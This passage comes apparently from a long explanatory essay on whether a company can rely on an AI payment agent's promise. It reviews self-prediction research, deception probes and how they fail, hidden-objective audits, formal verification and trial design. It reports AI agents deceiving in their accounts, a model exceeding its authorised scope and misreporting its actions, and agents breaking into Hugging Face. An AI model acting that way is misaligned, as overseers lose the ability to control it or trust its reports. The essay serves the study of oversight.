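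But the training also changed the habit, by about 27 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B and 5 for Gemma-4-31B. The same parameters store what a model has learned about itself and produce its behaviour. The record used for training therefore describes the model before training, and training it again on a new record could shift the behaviour again. If the company taught its agent about the agent's own payment habits, it would have to measure those habits again afterwards.

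The training didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour either. This helps explain an earlier, more hopeful result. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own response to a single prompt, such as its second word, and took the models' success as evidence of privileged access to themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with 30,000 examples, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its ability to report its rates of behaviour across situations barely changed, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19.

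They suggest that a model's response to one prompt already forms during the computation that produces it, so training only has to teach the model to report it. How often the model responds that way across many situations, by contrast, isn't present in any single computation. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. If it is right, an agent could learn to correctly predict whether it would pay the invoice in front of it and still be unable to predict how it will behave over a weekend.

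### Evidence that stated values predict behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge several studies in which a model's preferences or values did predict its behaviour in particular settings. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured models' preferences among entities and tested whether they influenced later behaviour. Earlier researchers had often told models how to act, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is following a preference or an instruction. A link between preferences and behaviour is therefore better evidence when it appears without such instructions.

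Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, inferred models' values from their replies to 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. The rankings predicted which value a model would favour in new questions, with accuracy ranging from 62% for o4-mini to 88% for Grok-4. For the four models they tested further, the rankings also predicted behaviour in longer conversations better than chance. But when they rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, the models overall refused just as often. Hua and colleagues describe the predictions as inconsistent and limited to settings without safety implications.

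Their ranking comes from graded replies, so it doesn't depend on a model describing itself. Neither does the ranking that Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* to predict risky behaviour. They gave more than 20 models 3,000 dilemmas and inferred each model's values from the actions it chose. These values were associated with risky choices in the dilemmas and with harmful behaviour on a separate benchmark.

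Chiu and colleagues also asked two of the models directly which values mattered more to them. Their stated rankings correlated negatively with the rankings inferred from their choices, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values when asked, but it came first in their choices. This is evidence against relying on stated values, although Blandfort and Pawar list the study among the favourable ones. The choices were only answers to written dilemmas with no consequences, so the study shows that a model's answer to a detailed case can differ from its answer to an abstract question, but not whether either matches what the model would do.

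The studies differ in design mainly in whether they compare a model with other models. A ranking of values can predict behaviour because most AI assistants share those values, and the favourable studies have no baseline that would reveal this. A shared pattern still helps the company set the starting odds, but it isn't evidence that this agent knows itself. Blandfort and Pawar did find one sign that a model's own answers add information. After they allowed for the average behaviour of other models, predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the model did. Some of that correlation may come from reading the items well, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

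The format of the questions also matters. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise the heavy use of questions that force a model to pick one of two answers. A model can answer such questions consistently and still behave differently from what its answers suggest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models and predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy, but it reports a gap between these preferences and what the models did when the preferred outcomes were supposed to motivate them.

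*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about their preferences with their choices in the final rounds of games, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The answers and choices differed most consistently on how much money the model itself ended up with. Differences on the partner's payoff and environmental outcomes varied with the game and the model.

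### Knowing the facts and acting on them

Self-prediction can also fail when an agent understands its situation but doesn't act accordingly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The model moved through a text map of a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs.

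The researchers estimated where the model believed it was from its internal activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given that estimated belief. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning first, and 0.268 when it could reason. The model's position was harder to read from its activations when it reasoned, so better information about the position doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap.

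These numbers depend on a rough estimate of gpt-oss-20b's values. With reasoning, that estimate predicted only 45% of moves in new positions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from errors in the estimated values.

Simpler observations support the same conclusion. In three cases, the model walked into a wall or locked door even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, and the model may not have used that knowledge when it chose its move. In a larger analysis, the researchers tracked 682 occasions when the model's preferred move changed while it was reasoning. At least one of its answers about its surroundings changed between right and wrong on only 14 of those occasions.

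Okcu and colleagues also added a single sentence to the model's reasoning, claiming that its second-choice move was correct. This changed the model's preferred move in 62.5% of cases where it had given its original choice at least 95% probability. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in about 10% of all cases. The payment agent will read a lot between Friday and Monday, which might change even a firm intention. But a sentence in an invoice would probably have less influence, because an invoice isn't part of the agent's own reasoning.

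The questions in this study were about walls and keys, and the model never had to predict its own behaviour. The findings therefore apply to the payment system only in a limited way, because an agent could correctly report on Saturday that an invoice has no approval and still pay it.

### Promises about situations the model has never met

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models predicted their own behaviour most accurately when they could see the exact items. The company can't show the agent the threatening letter that a supplier will write on Saturday night. A record of past behaviour helps less, and the agent has no record of unattended weekends. The company's question is therefore closest to the bare description, where the correlation was 0.04. The company could write a sample letter and ask the agent what it would do, but the answer would be about that letter and probably biased in the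 agent's favour.

Newly invented scenarios do not easily solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios from a description of each situation, then observed what the tested model did in them. Its behaviour there correlated with its behaviour in the real evaluations at only 0.14 on average, although the correlation was 0.56 for scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting someone die.

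When nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking how AI agents in general would behave. The company could ask its agent how often a capable agent would pay when a supplier threatens to stop deliveries. If the answer is high, the company has good reason to lower the 90% it started from. But the agent could give that answer whether or not it will give in to the letter, just as it could sincerely promise to resist in either case.

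## What inspection can settle before anyone relies on the promise

The company can examine the agent instead of asking it about itself. On Friday it can establish that the agent is unable to keep some promises, and it can arrange things so that the agent is unable to break others. The "only route" argument also rules out examination, because nobody can tell from an agent's present state what it will do in conditions that don't hold yet. That is true of most promises by today's AI agents, but not of every promise or every program.

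### Whether the agent has the means

Tang and colleagues built a checker that finds promises an agent cannot keep. Besides promises of reminders from a chatbot that won't be running to send them, it catches offers to email a summary when the agent has no email access, and promises such as "A colleague will call you back" when the agent cannot give a colleague the task.

They ran their requests in five setups. The table shows how often the small open-weight models failed when told nothing about their runtime.

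| Setup | Failed responses |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass tasks to staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of responses contained an empty promise and 8.7% claimed the agent had already done something it hadn't. The checker flags too many responses, but the total would still be at least 31.5% even if every flag that human annotators disputed were wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, mostly because it told users it couldn't do what they asked.

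The checker can decide whether a promise is feasible because that depends only on the agent's tools and on whether the agent can act later, schedule tasks, remember earlier conversations and hand work to people. A language model first works out what the agent promised, and it can get this wrong. Fixed rules then compare the promise with the agent's tools and abilities, which doesn't require seeing any future messages.

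No such list shows whether a model is willing to keep its promise. When the small models had a scheduler, they failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that required it. A plain description of their runtime lowered the failure rate to 25.0% in the setup without tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Similarly, the payment agent can still pay an unapproved invoice even if the approvals register stays online, and whether it does depends on how the model's parameters process Saturday's letter.

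### A program that demands proof

One party can, in principle, verify another's willingness in advance if it can read the other's whole decision procedure. Game theorists have studied this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 2.

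Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two such copies would both get 2 points, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program, because the remaining copy would then defect. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium. It is fragile because adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, as Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

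*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proof must follow from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express claims about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This isn't obvious, since each seems to need a proof about the other first. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

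1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B, and the second if there is a proof of A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of each, so both programs would cooperate.
3. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that whenever Peano arithmetic can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
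5. So a proof of "A and B" exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

The fourth step is the surprising one. Peano arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it proves anyway, although the claim sounds provable for any statement. It therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about programs. It can cooperate with a FairBot written in another programming language. The original version searches proofs of unlimited length, but Critch showed that versions with a high enough limit on proof length also cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding the required limit as an open problem.

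The default action when no proof is found also matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares a FairBot with a proof limit to its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions when they play each other. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so the mirror image must be the one that cooperates while its opponent defects. A company that grants access unless it can prove bad intent is in the same weak position.

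If the payment agent were a program the company could reason about this way, the company could verify its promise on Friday without a trial. An agent that wanted access would also have a reason to be provably faithful.

### Why people can't read an AI this well

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of FairBot's inventors, doesn't think people can use this method with AI. He and Nate Soares explain why in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying is a good bet only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. But a salesman who notices that a buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones may bring out the broken ones. Similarly, an AI might keep its deals only with parties that can tell whether it will.

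The AI could offer tools for reading its parameters, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people couldn't tell whether those tools worked. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, they add that engineers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece. The engineers can see every number in the model without knowing what it is thinking. The reasoning that some models write out is easier to read, but it can mislead.

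Their argument concerns a harder case than the payment agent. They want to know how an AI would decide after becoming superintelligent, when they think it would have no practical reason to keep a deal. The company only has to predict how one version of a model will behave until Monday, and it needs a probability above 95%, not a proof.

But partial knowledge doesn't give the same protection as FairBot's proof. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that are given only a probability for each program the opponent might be. One of them cooperates if the probability is high enough that the opponent is a program it can prove will cooperate. With the threshold set at 95%, this is close to the company's rule. Unlike FairBot, this program can end up cooperating with an opponent that defects, because the opponent may be one of the other programs.

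Duclaux and colleagues also prove that reading the other program doesn't help if each player could switch to any action without changing what the other player sees. The stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are then the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Similarly, examining more of the agent doesn't help the company if everything it sees would look the same in an agent that was going to pay the unapproved invoice. Behaviour on test inputs has this weakness whenever the agent can tell them from real ones.

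Language models can already play games of this kind by submitting programs and reading each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that the best models score above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about such programs. But nobody can read the payment agent's strategy that way, because it lies in the model's numerical parameters rather than in explicit code.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

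A result from computer science seems to rule out verification in advance, even for readable code. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as never paying an unapproved invoice, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program will ever pay an unapproved invoice. For any program P that has nothing to do with payments, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, pays an unapproved invoice. The new program pays the invoice if and only if P finishes, so the checker would show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

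The company may still be able to verify its particular agent despite the theorem. It is easy to prove that a program without access to the payment system never pays anything. It is also fairly easy to prove that a short program pays only approved invoices if it looks up each one in the register and stops when it finds no approval. Barasz and colleagues note that it is easy to construct two programs whose behaviour towards each other can't be settled by any proof in their system, but they designed FairBot and similar programs to avoid this problem. The company could likewise refuse access to any program that hasn't been proved faithful. It would turn away some faithful agents, but Rice's theorem would never cause it to accept an unfaithful one.

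Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to the weekend, because the agent will run for a limited time and read a limited amount of text. In principle, someone could run a copy of it on every possible input. But if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, a letter just 100 fragments long could be written in 10^500 ways, and nobody has a shortcut for checking that many cases in a large trained network.

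### Guarantees about a specified world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components for building AI systems that come with proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

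In a related 2023 proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that AI systems could find the proofs themselves, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about tools supplied by an AI, because a simple program can check a proof even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it. People still have to understand what the proof establishes.

For the payment agent, a useful guarantee might be simple. The company could route the agent's payments through a small program that forwards each one to the bank only if the register contains an approval for the same supplier, account and amount. A programmer could prove that the program works without having to understand the language model. The agent could not then pay an invoice without a matching approval in the register, whatever it read over the weekend.

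But the proof covers only what the company has specified. If someone has entered a forged approval, the gate will forward the payment, because "marked as approved" is a weaker condition than "approved by someone entitled to approve it". Levine gives a similar example of an AI tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The company's proof also assumes that the agent can't edit the register or reach the bank some other way, and the company has to check both assumptions separately.

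Yudkowsky and Soares raise a much broader version of this objection. They don't know of anything people could prove about an AI in an unknown environment that would guarantee the AI will be good for everyone. This is a strong objection to proving that an AI is safe in general, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "good for everyone". It is much weaker against a proof that every payment matches an entry in a register.

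The gate also replaces the agent's promise instead of verifying it. As with an accountant who confirms each payment, the company no longer relies on the agent to respect approvals. The company couldn't build a gate for a promise to use good judgement about which disputed invoices to hold back, because it couldn't specify good judgement.

### How much a lie detector would help

For promises like that, the company would have to look inside the model. The most common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers a model computes while processing text. They often measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

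Probes can do extremely well on this measure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception they hadn't seen in training. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.999 on clean data for a model with only a billion parameters. But the company also needs to know how many deceptive agents a probe would miss at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

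*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides such figures. Nine models were given everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under pressures that included official-looking notices, files that didn't work and threats to the agent's future use. A language model judged whether each agent's account matched the record of what it had seen and done. Among runs with a clear verdict, the judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's 472.

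They tested a probe for outright false claims on 332 runs by Gemini, 37 of which contained such a claim. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the runs with false claims. It caught 56.8% at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

Suppose the same rates applied to the payment agent's promise, and the probe wrongly flagged the same percentages of faithful agents. If the probe didn't flag the agent at the strictest setting, the company's confidence would rise from 90% to just under 92%. At the middle setting, it would rise to 95.3%, barely enough to justify granting access. The absence of a flag at the loosest setting would be strong evidence, although 37 examples are too few to show that the probe never misses.

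These calculations assume that every unfaithful agent is lying. Suppose instead that, of every 100 agents, 90 are faithful, 5 are lying and 5 sincerely misjudge themselves. A perfect lie detector would remove the 5 liars. Of the remaining 95 agents, 90 would be faithful, or 94.7%, which is still slightly below the company's break-even point.

There is also a serious problem with applying the *AgentDecept* figures to promises. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe may therefore have picked up contradictions between an agent's claims and earlier parts of the transcript. On Friday, nothing in the transcript contradicts the payment agent's promise, because the agent hasn't had a chance to break it.

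Probes that read the model's activations can also stop working after further training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which the average score across four models fell to 0.376 outside the probes' original domain. The training rewarded the models for answers that a program could verify and was not designed to defeat the probes. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that punishing an AI whenever a detector goes off could teach it to hide its thoughts, but this result suggests that a detector can fail even without such pressure.

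*The Truth Was Never Gone* also offers some hope, because the information seems to remain inside the model. Probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the model's final layer. Probes fitted only to compliant contexts scored near zero there, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round. A plausible explanation is that a compliant model gives the answer it represents as true, so a probe can't learn to distinguish "true" from "what the model will answer". Researchers need examples of deception to separate the two.

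Inspectors can also read an agent's written reasoning, which is currently useful. Levine notes that investigators of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 relied on transcripts in which AI agents reasoned about how to carry it out. But the payment agent's reasoning on Friday may include nothing about what it will think when it reads a threatening letter on Saturday.

Inspectors can also look for a hidden aim instead of a lie. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. Three teams found it, using methods that included interpretability, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and analysis of the training data. This shows that an audit can work, but one model with a planted aim isn't enough to estimate how often audits get it wrong. A company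 that rents its model from a developer also wouldn't normally have the training data.

### Whether detectors need trials

To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need examples they already know to be honest or deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that they don't have enough. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model might have produced it as a trained reflex, as part of a role, or because the prompt had changed what it believed.

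In one benchmark, a model is told that it is a secret service agent, and the President asks it whether some classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a novel. This would count as dishonest under the benchmark, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept to this so persistently that they think its belief about itself had really changed. If so, a detector that didn't flag this would be correct.

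Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes and observing how its actions change. If a model misleads people only when it expects to be believed, that is better evidence of strategic deception than a single false answer. But the labels used to validate a detector then depend on how models behave in situations researchers set up. A defender of the "only route" argument could therefore say that inspection is just an indirect form of testing.

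This reply is right about where the evidence comes from, but it doesn't show that the company has to test this promise. Doctors can use a blood test to find a disease before a patient has symptoms, even though researchers validated the test on patients who were already ill. Similarly, a detector validated on other agents could give the company evidence about its own agent before granting access. A reliable detector would refute the argument if the claim is that the company has to act on this agent's promise to learn whether the agent will keep it, but not if the claim is only that someone must have watched some agents keep or break their promises.

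It is harder to tell whether the validation carries over to a new agent. A blood test works because the disease has similar effects in different patients. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector likewise needs different cases of deception to have something in common inside the model. They imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored replies, some of them deceptive. No pattern in the storage would identify the deceptive replies, so a classifier that looked only at the model's internals couldn't find them. Real models don't work like that, but researchers don't yet know how much different cases of deception in these models have in common. The drop to 0.376 also shows that training can make a previously successful detector fail.

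A mathematical proof doesn't need this kind of validation. If the company has proved that its gate rejects every payment without a matching approval, watching it reject a thousand such payments adds nothing to the proof, though it could expose a mistaken assumption, such as an unnoticed second route to the bank.

Smith and colleagues still see promise in detecting deception by studying agents that take actions, because those actions can contradict what the agents say. The judge in *AgentDecept* assigns labels by comparing a report with a log, so it doesn't have to establish what the agent intended. Researchers could label promises the same way and train a detector on what was happening inside each agent when it made its promise. But they could label a promise only after the agent had had a chance to break it.

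## Testing a promise by acting on it

The payment company can also deliberately give its agent a chance to break the promise, using a sum the company can afford to lose. If the agent pays an invoice it should have held back, the ledger shows the payment, whether the agent lied, misjudged itself or changed its mind.

### Setting up a trial

Suppose the company puts off its decision for a week and runs a trial on Tuesday evening. The trial has five steps.

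1. The company writes down what would count as keeping the promise and what would count as breaking it.
2. It gives the agent access to something of limited value, in this case an account holding $500.
3. It observes what the agent does.
4. It updates the odds that the agent is faithful.
5. It grants or refuses weekend access according to a threshold it chose beforehand.

The first step, deciding beforehand what counts as a breach, guards against excuses. The agent might pay an invoice that a manager approved by phone but never entered in the register. A company that badly wants help at weekends will be inclined to overlook this, while one that already dislikes the agent will call it a breach. If the company has already decided that only the register counts, its feelings about the agent won't affect the judgment. It should also decide beforehand what would void the trial, such as the register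 going offline.

The agent also needs an opportunity to fail. If every invoice on Tuesday has an approval, faithful and unfaithful agents will both pay them all, and the likelihood ratio is 1. So the company leaves a disputed, unapproved $500 invoice in the pile. If the agent pays it, the company loses the $500. If the agent holds it back, the company gains only information, because its staff could have made the other payments themselves.

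A cap on the account doesn't necessarily spoil the trial, even though it protects the company against the agent it claims to be relying on. In *Therapeutic trust*, Carter (2022) gives the example of a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance. The parent is still trusting the teenager, because insurance only reduces the damage if something goes wrong. Hiring people to ride along is different, because it makes the failure itself less likely. The $500 cap is like the insurance, while an accountant who confirms each payment is like the people riding along. But the cap is like insurance only if the agent would behave the same way without it.

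### The trust game

Economists study a simple version of this situation in the laboratory. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) put people into anonymous pairs and gave each person $10. The first player could send any part of the $10 to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount. The second player could then return any part of the tripled sum, or nothing.

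If the first player sends all $10, the second player has $40. If the second player then returns between $10 and $30, neither is worse off than at the start. But a second player who cares only about money keeps everything, so a first player who expects this sends nothing.

In the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and they sent $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). The second players returned an average of $4.66, about 30% of the tripled money and less than the third that the first players needed to break even. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that senders also lost money on average in many later experiments. It adds that if people saw trust only as an investment, they would keep making bad investments.

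The design removed most of the usual reasons for returning money. Each pair played only once, and EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, explains that the procedure kept every decision completely anonymous. The second players therefore had no reputation to protect, contract to honour or punishment to fear. Berg and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour.

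*Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) explains that researchers use the game so widely because, in much of economic life, one party has to act before the other and nobody can enforce the deal cheaply. The payment company will be in this position over the weekend.

The first players learned how their partners behaved but had no second round in which to use the information. Berg and colleagues also ran a version in which new players saw how earlier ones had behaved, and found that under some conditions this strengthened the link between trust and reciprocity. The company could similarly ask other businesses how the same model has handled their payments. Those records would help the company choose its starting odds, although the other businesses' agents ran under different instructions.

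### The break-even probability

To decide how much evidence it needs, the company has to compare the possible gain with the possible loss. Let *p* be the probability that the agent keeps its promise, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't. On average, granting access is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Refusing access is worth nothing. Granting is the better choice when *pG* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

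*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With a gain of $2,000 and a loss of $38,000, it is 38,000/40,000, or 95%. In the trust game, suppose the second player will return either half of the tripled money or none of it. Someone who sends $10 then gains $5 or loses $10, so they should send it only if the second player is more than two-thirds likely to share.

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so the company can also make access worthwhile by reducing the possible loss. If it could cap the weekend's loss at $8,000 and still gain $2,000, the break-even probability would fall to 80%. Giving access to an agent that is 90% likely to be faithful would then gain the company $1,000 on average, even without a trial. In practice, a lower cap would probably reduce the gain too, because some large invoices would go unpaid until Monday.

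The formula also treats a loss of $38,000 as nineteen times as bad as missing a gain of $2,000. A company that would go bankrupt from the loss should require a higher probability than the formula gives, and the formula is a poor guide to irreversible losses.

### What two trials are worth

The company starts out 90% confident that the agent is faithful, which isn't enough. Suppose a faithful agent never pays the unapproved invoice, while an unfaithful agent pays it with probability one half, independently in each trial. A faithful agent is then twice as likely to keep the promise, so each kept promise doubles the odds that the agent is faithful. The odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 18 to 1 (94.7%) after one kept promise and 36 to 1 (97.3%) after two.

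Now suppose the company runs up to two trials, stops at the first breach, and grants weekend access only if the agent passes both. Out of 1,000 agents like this one, 900 are faithful. They pass both trials and earn the company $2,000 each, or $1.8 million in total. The other 100 are unfaithful:

- 50 fail the first trial and cost $500 each, or $25,000.
- 25 pass the first and fail the second, which costs another $12,500.
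- 25 pass both, get weekend access and cost $38,000 each, or $950,000.

That leaves $812,500, or about $812 per agent. Refusing outright is worth $0 and granting access at once is worth −$2,000, so running two trials is the best of the three policies. Nearly all of the improvement over granting access at once comes from keeping 75 of the 100 unfaithful agents away from the weekend's payments.

The same calculation gives the value of other numbers of trials:

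| Trials passed before access | Probability that the agent is faithful | Average value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −$2,000 |
| 1 | 94.7% | −$125 |
| 2 | 97.3% | $812 |
| 3 | 98.6% | $1,281 |
| 4 | 99.3% | $1,516 |

The first trial is worth running only because a second can follow it. Even if the agent passes the first, the probability is still just under 95%, so the company should refuse access either way. If it stopped there, it would have risked $500 for a result that couldn't change its decision.

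Each further trial is worth less than the one before. The third is worth about $469, the fifth about $117 and the sixth about $59. If each trial cost $100 in staff time, the company would do best to stop after the fifth.

These values depend heavily on how often unfaithful agents are assumed to pay the unapproved invoice. If they paid it only one time in ten, two kept promises would raise the probability to just 91.7%, and the company would need eight in a row to pass 95%. A lower starting estimate also increases the number needed. With the original payment rate but a starting estimate of 80%, two kept promises would raise the probability to 94.1%, so the company would need a third to pass 95%.

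Independence matters even more. Suppose half of the unfaithful agents always pay the invoice in a small trial and the other half never do, perhaps because they behave well only while little is at stake. The first trial removes the agents that always pay. Later trials remove none, so the probability stays at 94.7% however many the company runs. If it grants access anyway, it loses $125 on average instead of gaining $812. The company sees two kept promises in both cases, so it can't tell from them which assumption is right.

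Varying the trials can still make independence more plausible. An agent that holds back an ordinary unapproved invoice might pay one that comes with an urgent letter from the supplier.

### Why a breach teaches more than a kept promise

An agent's promise to pay only approved invoices covers every invoice it will see. One unapproved payment would break the promise, but no number of correct payments can prove that the agent will keep it, because the next one may still be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. He argued that observations can refute a general law but never prove it, so scientists should look for the tests a law is most likely to fail.

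The likelihood ratio expresses a similar idea. A kept promise is strong evidence only if an unfaithful agent would probably have broken it. The company should therefore choose invoices that would tempt an unfaithful agent, even though the agent is more likely to pass an easier trial. But Popper also denied that passing tests makes a general law more probable. The company can't accept that view, because it needs a probability to decide by Friday whether to rely on the promise.

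A broken promise does not prove that an agent is unfaithful, because a faithful agent might pay the wrong invoice if the register displayed an out-of-date page. If faithful agents made this mistake in 2% of trials and unfaithful agents broke the promise in 50%, one breach would divide the odds that the agent is faithful by 25, lowering the probability from 90% to about 26%. One kept promise would only raise it to about 94.6%. The breach is much more informative, but the company should check what went wrong before it blames the agent.

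David Hume raised a deeper problem with relying on past success. Any inference from the past to the future assumes that the future will resemble the past. People can't justify that assumption by pointing out that it has worked so far, because that argument relies on the same assumption.

Hume's problem still applies to the two-trial calculation, which assumes that an agent that would fail at the weekend also fails half of the small trials. Neither trial can establish this. The company can only look for reasons to think that Tuesday evening resembles the weekend, such as using the same model version, instructions, tools and memory, and the same kinds of invoices. Any remaining difference could lead the agent to break its promise on Saturday even if it kept it on Tuesday.

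Even under identical conditions, an agent with a clean record may still fail occasionally. For example, an agent that pays 3% of unapproved invoices has about a one in twenty chance of refusing 100 in a row. If ten more arrived over the weekend, it would have a 26% chance of paying at least one.

### How tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Failed tests recently led OpenAI to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. It announced the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

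Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same model had improved by being less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A payment agent could have the same problem, because the persistence that gets every approved invoice paid by Monday might also lead it to work around a missing approval.

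OpenAI found these problems before any customer depended on the model, so its checks were closer to staged tests than to trials. They could still justify a refusal, because overstepping in a test shows that a model can overstep, and OpenAI didn't need to know exactly how often it would do so for customers.

Passing such a test is harder to interpret, as the earlier GPT-6 Astra shows. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Both results can be correct because they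 come from different situations. A customer who had seen only the 0% could easily have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was generally better at staying within its authority.

Because OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will find out how often the model would have overstepped when customers used it. Similarly, if the payment company refuses an agent access after a failed trial, it will never know whether the weekend would have gone well. Its records can show that an agent it accepted was unfaithful, but not that one it turned away was faithful.

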